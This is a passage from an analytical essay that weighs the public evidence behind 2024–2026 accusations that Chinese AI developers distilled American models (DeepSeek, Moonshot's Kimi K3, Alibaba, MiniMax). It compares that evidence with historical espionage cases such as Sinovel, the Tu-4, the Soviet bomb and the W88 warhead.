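| June 2026 | Anthropic on Alibaba | Provider logs | Very little |
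| July 2026 | The White House on Moonshot | Unspecified "information" | K3's dates, answers and weights |
| September 2026 | Three US security agencies on six developers | Unstated, presumably intelligence and company reports | Whether the named teachers existed in time |

### OpenAI on DeepSeek

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reports that in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, the paid service that lets other software use its models. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

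South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek’s AI distillation theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled GPT models to train its own models. OpenAI made a weaker claim to Bloomberg, saying it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" but did not describe any. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* notes that OpenAI had provided no proof.

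In its letter of 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the letter concerned the training of R1's successor. Nobody outside DeepSeek could examine that model yet, so OpenAI must have inferred the purpose from the requests or from unpublished information. The same day, Google complained of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly.

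### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has given the most detail. The table shows its figures, in which an exchange is one request and Claude's answer to it:

| Developer | Exchanges | Anthropic's stated link to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
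| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and dates that fit MiniMax's public product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Operators "affiliated" with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory |

The first three come from Anthropic's announcement of 23 February 2026, which attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the three laboratories together. The Alibaba figures come from a 10 June letter to two senators. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts.

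SCSP warns that these are allegations by the provider and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its February attributions, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. It shares technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities, but the public has only an approximate example of one prompt.

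Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In its June letter, it asked for penalties on companies that distil American models and repeated its support for limits on chip exports. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the company had filed that month to sell shares to the public. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but they are a good reason to want someone outside the company to check them.

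The counts are also hard to convert into an amount of training data. A model that writes software may send dozens of requests while working on one problem. At 30 requests per problem, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would cover 960,000 problems. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts, so the campaign could have produced about one such set.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer, and Lambert thinks they were probably used for a small experiment or to help start an internal model. But a small number can still have a large effect, as the s1 model showed.

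### From a request to a trained model

To show from provider logs that a particular model learned from a teacher model's answers, an accuser has to establish that the accounts belonged to the developer, and that the developer kept the answers for training and used the resulting data to train that model.

If an inspector were 95% sure of the first step, 80% sure of the second if the first is true, and 70% sure of the third if the first two are true, the probability of all three would be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%. Most of the published evidence concerns the first step, who owned the accounts, but even perfect proof of that would raise the probability only to 56%.

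The content of the requests helps show whether they were meant to collect training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to produce replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Such requests are more useful for training a chatbot than for ordinary work. A request to fix a program is more ambiguous, because an AI developer's engineers might just want the program fixed, or might be testing Claude to see how their own model compares.

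Anthropic came closest to showing the third step in the case of MiniMax. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax appears to have been collecting the best available answers for a model still in training, but the evidence doesn't show which answers it used or how they affected the model.

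The accusers' evidence may also overlap. The Next Web reports that in an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, committed the government to sharing intelligence about distillation with American laboratories. Anthropic was already passing its own findings to the authorities. When a company and a government agency later accuse the same developer, both may be relying on the same logs. If so, a single mistake could lead to both accusations, and the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

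### The advisory's dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI give the broadest public list of teacher models and the student models allegedly trained on their outputs in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government probably knew.

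The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. But the amount of text a company collects doesn't show how much its models depend on that text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of a teacher's text would be less than 0.1% of that. Such a small share doesn't refute the agencies' conclusion, because a small amount of text can matter a great deal in the last stages of training.

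Outsiders can at least check the dates. The advisory names twelve models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The table compares their release dates with DeepSeek's own releases:

| Date | DeepSeek released | Teachers on the list that became available |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
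| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| March 2025 | V3-0324 | |
| April 2025 | | Previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | |

The other two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

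Eight of the twelve teacher models definitely came out after the first R1, so they can't have helped train it. Later versions explain part of this mismatch, because DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3. Claude 3.7 could have helped train the May 2025 version of R1, and GPT-5 could have helped train V3.2. GPT-5 is less likely to have helped train V3.1, which came out only two weeks after it, and it can't have helped train any R1, because the last version came out in May, before GPT-5.

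No later version explains the end date. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could hardly have distilled them by the middle of the year. The correct end date is probably late 2025, and the agencies probably combined the teachers of several versions into one list. If so, the accusation may well be true of V3.2. But most of the list is irrelevant to the two models that made DeepSeek famous, and to the first V3's training cost of $5.6 million, which the advisory calls misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

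Of the teachers the advisory lists, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available for the first R1. This fits what OpenAI said in January 2025, but neither model was built to write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1 was, and it ranked near the top when Rawat and colleagues looked for R1's teacher, though they used a poor reference model. The advisory doesn't list o1, so the two public sources of evidence about R1 differ on its teacher.

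The advisory has similar problems elsewhere. It says that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model in late 2025, but MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, a later version could explain this. Moonshot's list includes the same Google image model twice, once under its official name and once as "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

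The summary is careless, but the agencies may still have logs, intercepted messages or documents that would settle every one of these points. Outsiders have only the summary, and its errors make it harder to accept on trust.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The dispute over Kimi K3 also depends on dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The government restricted it three days later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). The Next Web reports that the commerce secretary had signed an order barring foreign nationals from using it, and that Anthropic switched it off to comply. Fable 5 seems to have returned on 1 July, and Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July.

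On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, NDTV reports. He did not publish the information. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, then called the alleged distillation "a heist". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that the next day Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

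Xian counted from 1 July and left out the three days in June, so Fable 5 was available for about 18 days before K3 came out. By Anthropic's figures, the Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At a tenth of that rate, Moonshot could have collected more than a million exchanges in 18 days.

But that is too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so Fable 5 can only have contributed to the last stages. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claims that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, but gives no proof. Xian's joke is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's answers, but not to the narrower claim that Moonshot used some of them to finish it.

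Outside experts disagree even about that. Lambert doubts it because of the timing, though he thinks Fable 5 could help later models. Zvi thinks distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", clearly contributed to K3 but is nowhere near a full explanation of it. He wrote this before the White House accusation and didn't have access to Moonshot's data either.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded that K3 appears to be a very good model. His concession is more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot, K3's developer. Ball apparently also thinks that distillation can't explain K3's ability, but this claim is second-hand. It comes from hotter.myaddr.dev's *Kimi K3 scares frontier labs and the distillation debate*, which summarizes a video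 by a commentator called Theo.

The same summary mentions a public dataset of more than two million Fable traces. If the dataset was online before K3 was finished, Moonshot could have trained K3 on Fable 5's answers without querying the model itself. If it did, the White House would be right that K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers but possibly wrong about how Moonshot got them.

K3's behaviour fits distillation from an older model at least as well. One of the dated identifiers it gave for itself in Greenblatt's tests belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on text from that model. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. They also name four earlier Claude models that they say it distilled, but Opus 4.5 isn't among them.

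The US government's tests of K3, which NIST (2026) updated on 12 August, measured how well it can attack computer networks. No public study seems to have used K3's weights to look for a teacher model.

Such a study would be difficult. Tests that compare weights wouldn't help, because a student model has its own weights. The method by Rawat and colleagues needs an earlier Kimi model as the reference, and if Moonshot has been distilling Claude since mid-2025, as the advisory claims, recent Kimi models have learned from Claude too. The original K2 of July 2025 might be a cleaner reference, but it is much smaller than K3. The inspector would also have to show that Fable 5 fits better as the teacher than older Claude models, which probably write much like it. Customers can't see Claude's full reasoning, which is the text that would help the inspector most.

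A watermark would be much easier to test for, but Anthropic probably introduced one too late for K3 to have inherited it. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September and which Anthropic says is watermarked. The paper uses Claude Sonnet 5, released on 29 June, for comparison, on the assumption that its text has no watermark. If Fable 5 had none either, K3 can't have inherited one. The owner of the watermark's key could test a future Kimi model for the watermark.

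### Teachers named in Chinese papers

The best public evidence that Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers comes from their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published the results in November 2026. Some of the papers name both the teacher model and the student model trained on its answers, so readers don't have to infer that the collected answers were used for training.

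One project, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained a Qwen model on answers from o1. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a third, from February 2026, the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, then used the plans to train a smaller model to do the same.

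Alibaba's paper is the most relevant to the accusations because it shows that Alibaba, which Anthropic later accused, had trained Qwen models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But those outputs weren't from Anthropic's models, and the Qwen models trained on them were small. The paper doesn't establish that Alibaba ran the campaign Anthropic described a year later, or that answers from that campaign went into Alibaba's best models.

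In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) makes a similar argument about DeepSeek. He says the company's own paper describes using external data to improve R1. This is weaker evidence than a named teacher model would be, because external data need not come from an American model.

The review shows that the practice is widespread. According to The Straits Times, Chinese companies have developed software to automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the material. The review can't show how common the practice is among the leading models, because developers choose what to publish. A company that distilled a model without permission has good reason not to name it, so the papers probably leave out the most disputed cases.

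The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, and a manufacturing policy that eight agencies published in January 2026 includes guidance on it. The documents don't instruct companies to distil American models. They are consistent with the advisory's claim that Beijing probably knows about the campaigns, but they aren't evidence that Beijing ordered them.

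### Replies from the companies and Beijing

The accused companies have mostly said nothing to reporters. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Bloomberg in January 2025, Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, and Moonshot did not respond to NDTV's report, though Xian replied on his own account. Their silence is poor evidence either way, because a company that had not done what it was accused of might still want to avoid a dispute with the American government, and one that had bought the answers legally might not want to name the seller.

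At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese officials that collecting the outputs of American models could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and that it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times. This account comes from the US side, and China's internet regulator and industry ministry did not respond to Reuters.

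That reply concerns permission and isn't a denial that companies used the outputs. Shen reports that several AI experts raised a related objection to the K3 accusation, which is that a model's output isn't copyrighted. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also implied that some distillation isn't theft when he threatened sanctions on 23 July over covert, large-scale distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft".

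American developers may also have distilled Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 is a possible teacher of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, though this is highly uncertain. Even if it was the teacher, the case would differ from the Chinese ones because DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allows distillation, so OpenAI could have run the model on its own machines without breaking anyone's terms.

Chinese developers seem unsure what is allowed. In recent months some have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs for training begins, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters.

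## Stolen designs inferred from weapons tests and finished machines

Companies and governments accused rivals of building machines and weapons from stolen designs long before anyone accused an AI developer of distillation. Court cases, confessions and memoirs have since settled some of these disputes, so we can check how good the physical evidence was. The best evidence was stolen material found inside the product. Copied details that served no purpose were also good evidence. Similar performance was much weaker evidence, and American analysts had little else when they first suspected China of using the design of the W88, the warhead on US Trident submarine missiles.

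### Sinovel's turbines

AMSC, formerly American Superconductor, sold the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel the control systems for its wind turbines. In March 2011 Sinovel began refusing deliveries. That June, AMSC engineers in China were working on a Sinovel turbine that had been running a trial version of their software. The software should have stopped the turbine when the trial ended, but the blades kept turning. The engineers copied the program, and their colleagues in Austria found that somebody had altered it in ways that required AMSC's source code, the human-readable text from which a program is made.

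The AMSC software in the turbine was suspicious because AMSC had never supplied that version. Sinovel was a customer, so the presence of AMSC software would not have been suspicious by itself. AMSC knew what it had sold, but an outside inspector would have had to learn that from the company's records.

Records also showed how the code left AMSC. According to the Justice Department, Sinovel persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who headed automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to change employers and steal the code. He secretly downloaded it on 7 March 2011 from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Sinovel then commissioned several turbines in Massachusetts and loaded them with software compiled from the stolen code. The American builders of those turbines helped the case against Sinovel.

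In January 2018, after an 11-day trial, a Wisconsin jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese wind turbine maker found guilty of stealing US trade secrets* (2018) puts AMSC's losses at $800 million.

The program in the turbines showed that Sinovel had the code and had built products with it. Evidence in other cases has rarely shown both. The closest AI equivalent would be finding a competitor's weights running on a developer's servers.

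### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union, not yet at war with Japan, interned the aircraft and refused to return them. Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. That August, three Tu-4s flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers could have taken them for the three interned B-29s, but a passenger version of the same design followed, which showed that the Soviet Union had built its own.

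The general shape of the Tu-4 was modest evidence of copying, since two teams designing a four-engine long-range bomber might arrive at similar shapes. Smaller design choices were stronger evidence. One of Tupolev's deputies recalled that engineers needed a general's permission just to use Soviet parachutes instead of the American type. Popular accounts add that the copy included a repair patch and a stray hole from one of the original aircraft. Those stories are hard to confirm, but a copied patch would be as convincing as a fictitious telephone directory entry that reappears in a competitor's directory.

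The Soviet engineers used their own engines and guns, and they had to adapt the copied structure to metal sheets in metric thicknesses. The copied details therefore showed where the airframe's design came from, but not who had designed the engines.

Tupolev's team reproduced needless details because it had orders to make an exact copy quickly. A team with more freedom and experience would have kept the useful ideas and redesigned the rest, leaving much less evidence of copying. A product without needless details may therefore still have drawn on stolen designs.

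### The first Soviet nuclear test

The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust. Chemists found that the dust came from a plutonium bomb rather than a reactor accident, and that the bomb had exploded around the end of August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

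The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Dust from the test revealed plutonium but couldn't show the copying, because a Soviet team working alone might have chosen plutonium too. The date seemed more suspicious, because the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely time for a first Soviet bomb. But the early test could also have meant that the CIA's estimate was poor.

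Intercepted messages and a confession proved the espionage. American codebreakers had deciphered parts of Soviet intelligence cables from the war, and these pointed to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. His confession in January 1950 established that Moscow had received the design, but not what Soviet scientists had done with it. In the early 1990s Yuli Khariton, who had led the Soviet design laboratory, acknowledged that the 1949 device was a copy.

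Khariton's laboratory also tested its own design in 1951. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the theft may have saved two or three years. This estimate is uncertain because the scientists behind the 1951 device had already studied the American one.

### What China's tests showed

China carried out underground nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, and some American analysts came to suspect that it was testing warheads based on stolen designs. The suspicion became public in 1999, partly through a report by a U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox.

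An underground test usually traps its debris, so the analysts had less to examine than the chemists of 1949. Seismic waves give a rough idea of an explosion's force but not the weight of the device, so the analysts had to combine estimates of the force with what they knew about China's testing practices and missiles to conclude that it was developing small, light warheads. China was then working on the DF-31, a road-mobile missile that needed a lighter warhead than the country's large silo-based missiles.

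That conclusion about the purpose of the tests seems sound, and the critics of the Cox Report did not seriously dispute it. But the tests are weak evidence of theft, because any country that wants a mobile missile needs a light warhead. Suppose that 95% of experienced weapons programmes would have reached this stage by the 1990s with stolen designs, and 80% without them. By the odds rule, China's tests would then raise the probability of theft from 20% to only 23%.

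The Cox Committee argued that China could not have developed modern thermonuclear warheads alone because it had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. Inferring distillation from a low training budget is the same kind of argument. The physicist Richard Garwin, in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, points out that Britain also carried out 45 tests. But the comparison is imperfect because the United States shared weapons information with Britain from 1958.

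China's earlier record is a better reason to doubt the argument. Garwin notes that China tested its first hydrogen bomb a little over two years after its first atomic bomb. The United States had taken seven years. The espionage the committee described began only in the late 1970s, so China had already shown that it could progress quickly with few tests. China had received Soviet help in the 1950s, but this ended before its first test.

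### The document of 1995

In 1995 a walk-in, someone who volunteers information to an intelligence agency, approached the CIA outside China and handed over a Chinese government document marked secret. The document contained information about the W88 warhead that the United States still classified, and technical information about other American warheads.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. Nobody has explained why China would reveal its own espionage. *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique published at Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), calls the episode "somewhat bizarre".

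The walk-in's loyalties matter little in judging whether China had the information, because American experts could compare the document with their own secret files. If it contained correct figures that had never been published, its author must have had access to them, whoever delivered it. But an intelligence service that chooses which document to hand over can make its knowledge look larger or smaller than it is, so the document was poor evidence of how much else China had.

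It also matters whether the figures were unknown outside the US government, because a government can go on classifying a number that researchers have already published. Johnston and colleagues did not have the document and could not tell how far it went beyond published reference books on nuclear weapons. Hui Zhang's 2025 history of the Chinese programme reports that scientists from Los Alamos re-examined the papers and found the supposed secrets fairly basic. They thought the specifications were meant for manufacturers of re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere) rather than for weapons designers.

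The document also did not show where the leak had happened. The Department of Energy compared a list of people who had worked on the W88 with a list of people who had travelled to China or met Chinese visitors, and by the spring of 1995 it had a suspect at Los Alamos, Wen Ho Lee. But Johnston and colleagues note that other parts of the weapons complex, the Defense Department and contractors also held classified design information. Too many people had access for access alone to identify one person, and the same is true of a chatbot that anyone can question.

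Prosecutors never charged Lee with giving W88 secrets to China. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. A Justice Department review later found that the Department of Energy had misrepresented its own experts' limited conclusions to the FBI, which then ignored other possible suspects and places. *The Predicate*, a chapter of that review, separates the question of whether the experts had found that secret data had reached China from the question of whether they had ruled out that China had made its advances independently.

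### Having the information and using it

One genuine document can establish that a country has obtained a secret. To show that the country used it, investigators need to know whether its designers copied the stolen design, borrowed one idea from it, checked their own results against it, or did not use it at all.

China almost certainly did not copy the W88. Panofsky, the physicist who wrote the Stanford chapter on nuclear weapons, writes that the device China tested was thought to be larger and was "not even remotely a copy". Congressman John Spratt, in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, agrees that China had not replicated the W88, but he calls what it tested a "W-88 derivative". Spratt had served on the Cox Committee and heard classified testimony, so he may have known more than Panofsky could publish. However, he does not explain why he calls the device a derivative, and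 anyone who already believed that China had used the stolen information would be likely to see a similar device that way.

Garwin argues that China would not have reproduced the W88 even if it had every detail of the design. The Americans had designed the warhead and its re-entry vehicle for the very high accuracy needed to destroy missile silos. China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States and planned to use them only in retaliation, against cities, so it would have paid for accuracy it didn't need.

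This is a good argument that China did not copy the W88, but it doesn't show whether China borrowed from the design. By 1999 China had 35 years of experience with nuclear weapons. Unlike Tupolev's engineers, its designers could have taken an idea from the W88 and built a warhead that suited their own missiles. An inspector who took the Chinese warhead apart might find no American detail in it. No American inspector has publicly reported examining one.

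Some kinds of help would leave nothing to find. The American intelligence agencies thought espionage had let China concentrate on promising approaches and avoid others. A designer who learns that an approach works can skip the failures a competitor went through, but the finished device would look the same if the designer had found the approach by luck.

The dates show that China could have used W88 information in its tests of the 1990s, but they don't prove that it did. Spratt gives the intelligence agencies' estimate that China obtained the information between 1984 and 1988, before those tests. Zhang replies that Chinese scientists had mastered an important idea for smaller warheads years before the alleged theft. If he is right, China didn't need American secrets for that idea, though it could still have used them for others.

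The same problem arises with the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. China tested one in 1988. American officials believed that China had stolen design information on the U.S. version, the W70, in the late 1970s, while China says it began its own project in 1977. Both could be true, and the test doesn't show how much the stolen information or China's own work contributed to the bomb.

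### Four accounts of the W88 case

The CIA's director appointed a team from across the government to assess the damage. Its members included weapons designers from the national laboratories, and their leader told them to separate what they knew, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they guessed from experience. The unclassified findings came out in April 1999, a month before the public version of the Cox Report. China rejected the charges as "groundless" and published a longer refutation in July. The Stanford critique followed in December.

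| | Did China have secret W88 information? | Did it use the information? | How much did it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence damage assessment | Yes, but the extent is unknown | Probably | Impossible to separate from other sources |
| Cox Report | Yes | Yes, in building and testing new warheads | Years of work |
| Stanford critique | Only if the document went beyond published facts | No public evidence | Little of military importance |
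| China | No, the figures were public | No | Nothing |

The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) reports that China obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. The assessment team also listed China's other sources, including conferences, contact with foreign scientists, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined". The team could therefore judge that espionage had probably helped, but not by how much. It thought China was more likely to have used the information to inform its own programme than to replicate American weapons.

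U.S. intelligence agencies did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reports that after briefing Congress, a senior intelligence official said of the espionage, "We can't determine how much they got."

The Cox Committee went much further, writing that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own". Spratt voted for the report but had objected to that sentence. He points out that the United States had carried out 1,045 tests and built more than 30,000 nuclear weapons. The independent panel that reviewed the damage assessment found "major gaps" in the Chinese programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*.

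Spratt also explains how the committee came to overstate its case. It began by investigating satellite launches and learned of the W88 only in mid-October 1998, less than three months before it finished its classified report. It held two hearings on the W88, relied on a few witnesses without the technical background to judge the losses, and did not check their testimony with the laboratories' weapons experts. The published report states that the United States never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types. Like the wrong dates in the 2026 advisory on distillation, this mistake doesn't refute the main accusation, but it shows that nobody had checked the text carefully.

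The Stanford assessment was based on the public version of the committee's report, and it acknowledges that some of the committee's evidence may have remained secret. Its editor, Michael May, was a former director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that the committee criticised, and one of the assessment's authors worked there. Even so, any reader can check its point that the published report never traces a Chinese warhead to an American source.

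China, which had the most obvious interest in denying the theft, said that the size, weight and shape of the American warheads were available in open publications and on the internet, and that nobody could build a weapon from them. The second claim is plausible, and American experts said much the same, but it doesn't rebut the evidence that the document contained classified information. Hu Side, who directed China's nuclear weapons laboratory, said that the Americans had given away the main secret by proving that such weapons worked, and "everything else we did on our own". He also argued that any designer who has to fit a warhead into a smaller missile will reach similar solutions.

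The argument was partly about two different stages, testing warheads and deploying them. The Congressional Research Service (2000) quotes President Clinton as saying in April 1999 that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years. He could have been right even if China had used stolen information in every test of the 1990s, because it had not yet deployed a new warhead. China put the DF-31 missile into service in the following decade, but that didn't show where its warhead design came from.

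### What each claim rested on

The public record supports the committee's claims to very different degrees:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| China was developing smaller warheads | Observation of its tests, combined with knowledge of its missiles |
| China had classified information on the W88 | The walk-in's document |
| China stole neutron bomb information again in the mid-1990s | One intelligence report, whose reliability nobody had established |
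| The tested warheads drew on American designs | Conjecture from similar performance, dates and the document |
| The theft saved China years | Conjecture, supported mainly by the number of Chinese tests |
| China's next missiles would carry warheads with American elements | Forecast |

Spratt's list of losses shows how a claim that China had classified facts about a warhead could turn into a claim that it had design information. By his account, the agencies were sure that China had design information on only two warheads, the W70 and the W88. For four others, China had classified facts that were not design information. The committee counted seven warheads, and it wrote in its opening sentence that China had stolen design information on America's "most advanced thermonuclear weapons". Spratt thinks a reader could take this to mean all of those weapons, and he says the committee found no evidence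 of that.

The committee conceded later in its report that it was hard to say how far the losses had accelerated the country's work, because it did not know everything China had acquired or how capable China's designers were. The designers' ability affects the estimate of years saved because a few secrets would have helped a weak programme a great deal, whereas a strong one might have been about to discover them anyway.

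The Soviet case remained uncertain in the same way until Khariton and his colleagues described their work. Chinese designers have also written about theirs, and Zhang used such accounts in his history. He concludes that public information cannot show which ideas, if any, China took from American programmes, but that Chinese experts must have done most of the calculations and engineering themselves.

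## Simulation code and old test data in place of nuclear tests

Calculations like those need simulation programs. In 1999 American investigators found that Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist suspected in the W88 case, had copied the laboratory's own programs, known as legacy codes, onto portable tapes. A state that obtained such a code might build a new warhead with fewer tests of its own. Nobody could find the code by taking the warhead apart, because the designers can keep it on their own computers, whereas Sinovel had to load its stolen software into its turbines.

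### What a code gets from past tests

The equations in a legacy code come from physics, but some of what happens in a nuclear explosion is too poorly understood to calculate from theory alone. Designers fill the gaps with settings that they adjust until the code reproduces measurements from real tests.

A car maker's program for predicting braking distances can have the same weakness. Suppose a car stops in 8 metres from 40 km/h, 18 metres from 60 and 32 metres from 80, and the programmers fit a straight line to these three tests:

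$$d = 19.3 + 0.6\,(v-60)$$

where $v$ is the speed and $d$ is the predicted distance. The line misses each test by less than a metre and a half. At 50 km/h, between two of the tests, it predicts 13.3 metres and the car needs 12.5. At 160 km/h it predicts 79 metres, but braking distance really grows with the square of the speed, and the car needs 128. A weapons code contains far better physics than a straight line. Its users still can't be sure how wrong it is about a weapon unlike any that somebody has tested.

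For this reason, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) expects states that stop testing to deploy only designs within the range of those they have already tested, if they want to be confident that the weapons will work. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Holdren, Agnew and colleagues, 2002), an earlier study for the US National Academy of Sciences, reached the same conclusion about the United States and did not expect better computers to change it. A new American weapon would still need a "credible test pedigree", unless the government accepted much less confidence or went back to simpler designs.

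A stolen simulation code gives the thief some of the benefit of the victim's nuclear tests, because the test results shaped the code's settings. The benefit is greatest for a warhead that resembles the victim's. For a different design, the code may be unreliable, and the thief needs other test data to correct it.

According to the National Academy of Sciences study, receiving computer codes could reduce the number of tests a state needs to master smaller warheads. If the state had complete blueprints, a single full-scale test could confirm that they were genuine and that it had followed them correctly.

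### American weapons without American tests

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992 and has since maintained its arsenal through a programme called stockpile stewardship. Technicians inspect stored weapons for signs of ageing. Scientists run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and compare the results with simulations and records of old tests. If they find a problem, the weapons factories repair or replace the affected part.

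Ending nuclear tests changed this work less than one might expect. Holdren and colleagues report that most American tests had served to develop new designs, and that nobody had ever identified a need to explode stored weapons at regular intervals. The government carried out at most one "stockpile confidence" test a year, and all but two of these used newly made weapons. Holdren's panel thought that by 2002 the technical case for trusting the stockpile was better than when testing stopped.

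Ten years later, the National Research Council found that the methods for maintaining weapons without tests had improved more than the 2002 panel had expected. Refurbishment had extended the lives of existing warheads. The council thought the United States could continue this way for the foreseeable future, as long as it kept paying for inspections, factories, experiments and skilled staff, and the weapons had enough margin to work even if the calculations were somewhat wrong.

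Simulation is therefore only part of the programme, and Holdren and colleagues warned against letting spending on supercomputers and large experimental machines crowd out inspection and manufacturing. The 2002 panel included Garwin and Panofsky, both critics of the Cox Report. According to the Arms Control Association, it also included three former directors of the weapons laboratories, who had good reason to know what the labs could do without tests.

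The American record is good evidence that a state can keep tested weapons working without further tests. But it is little help in judging whether a state could design a new weapon with another country's code, because the United States has the original test records and many of the people who understand them.

### What Wen Ho Lee copied

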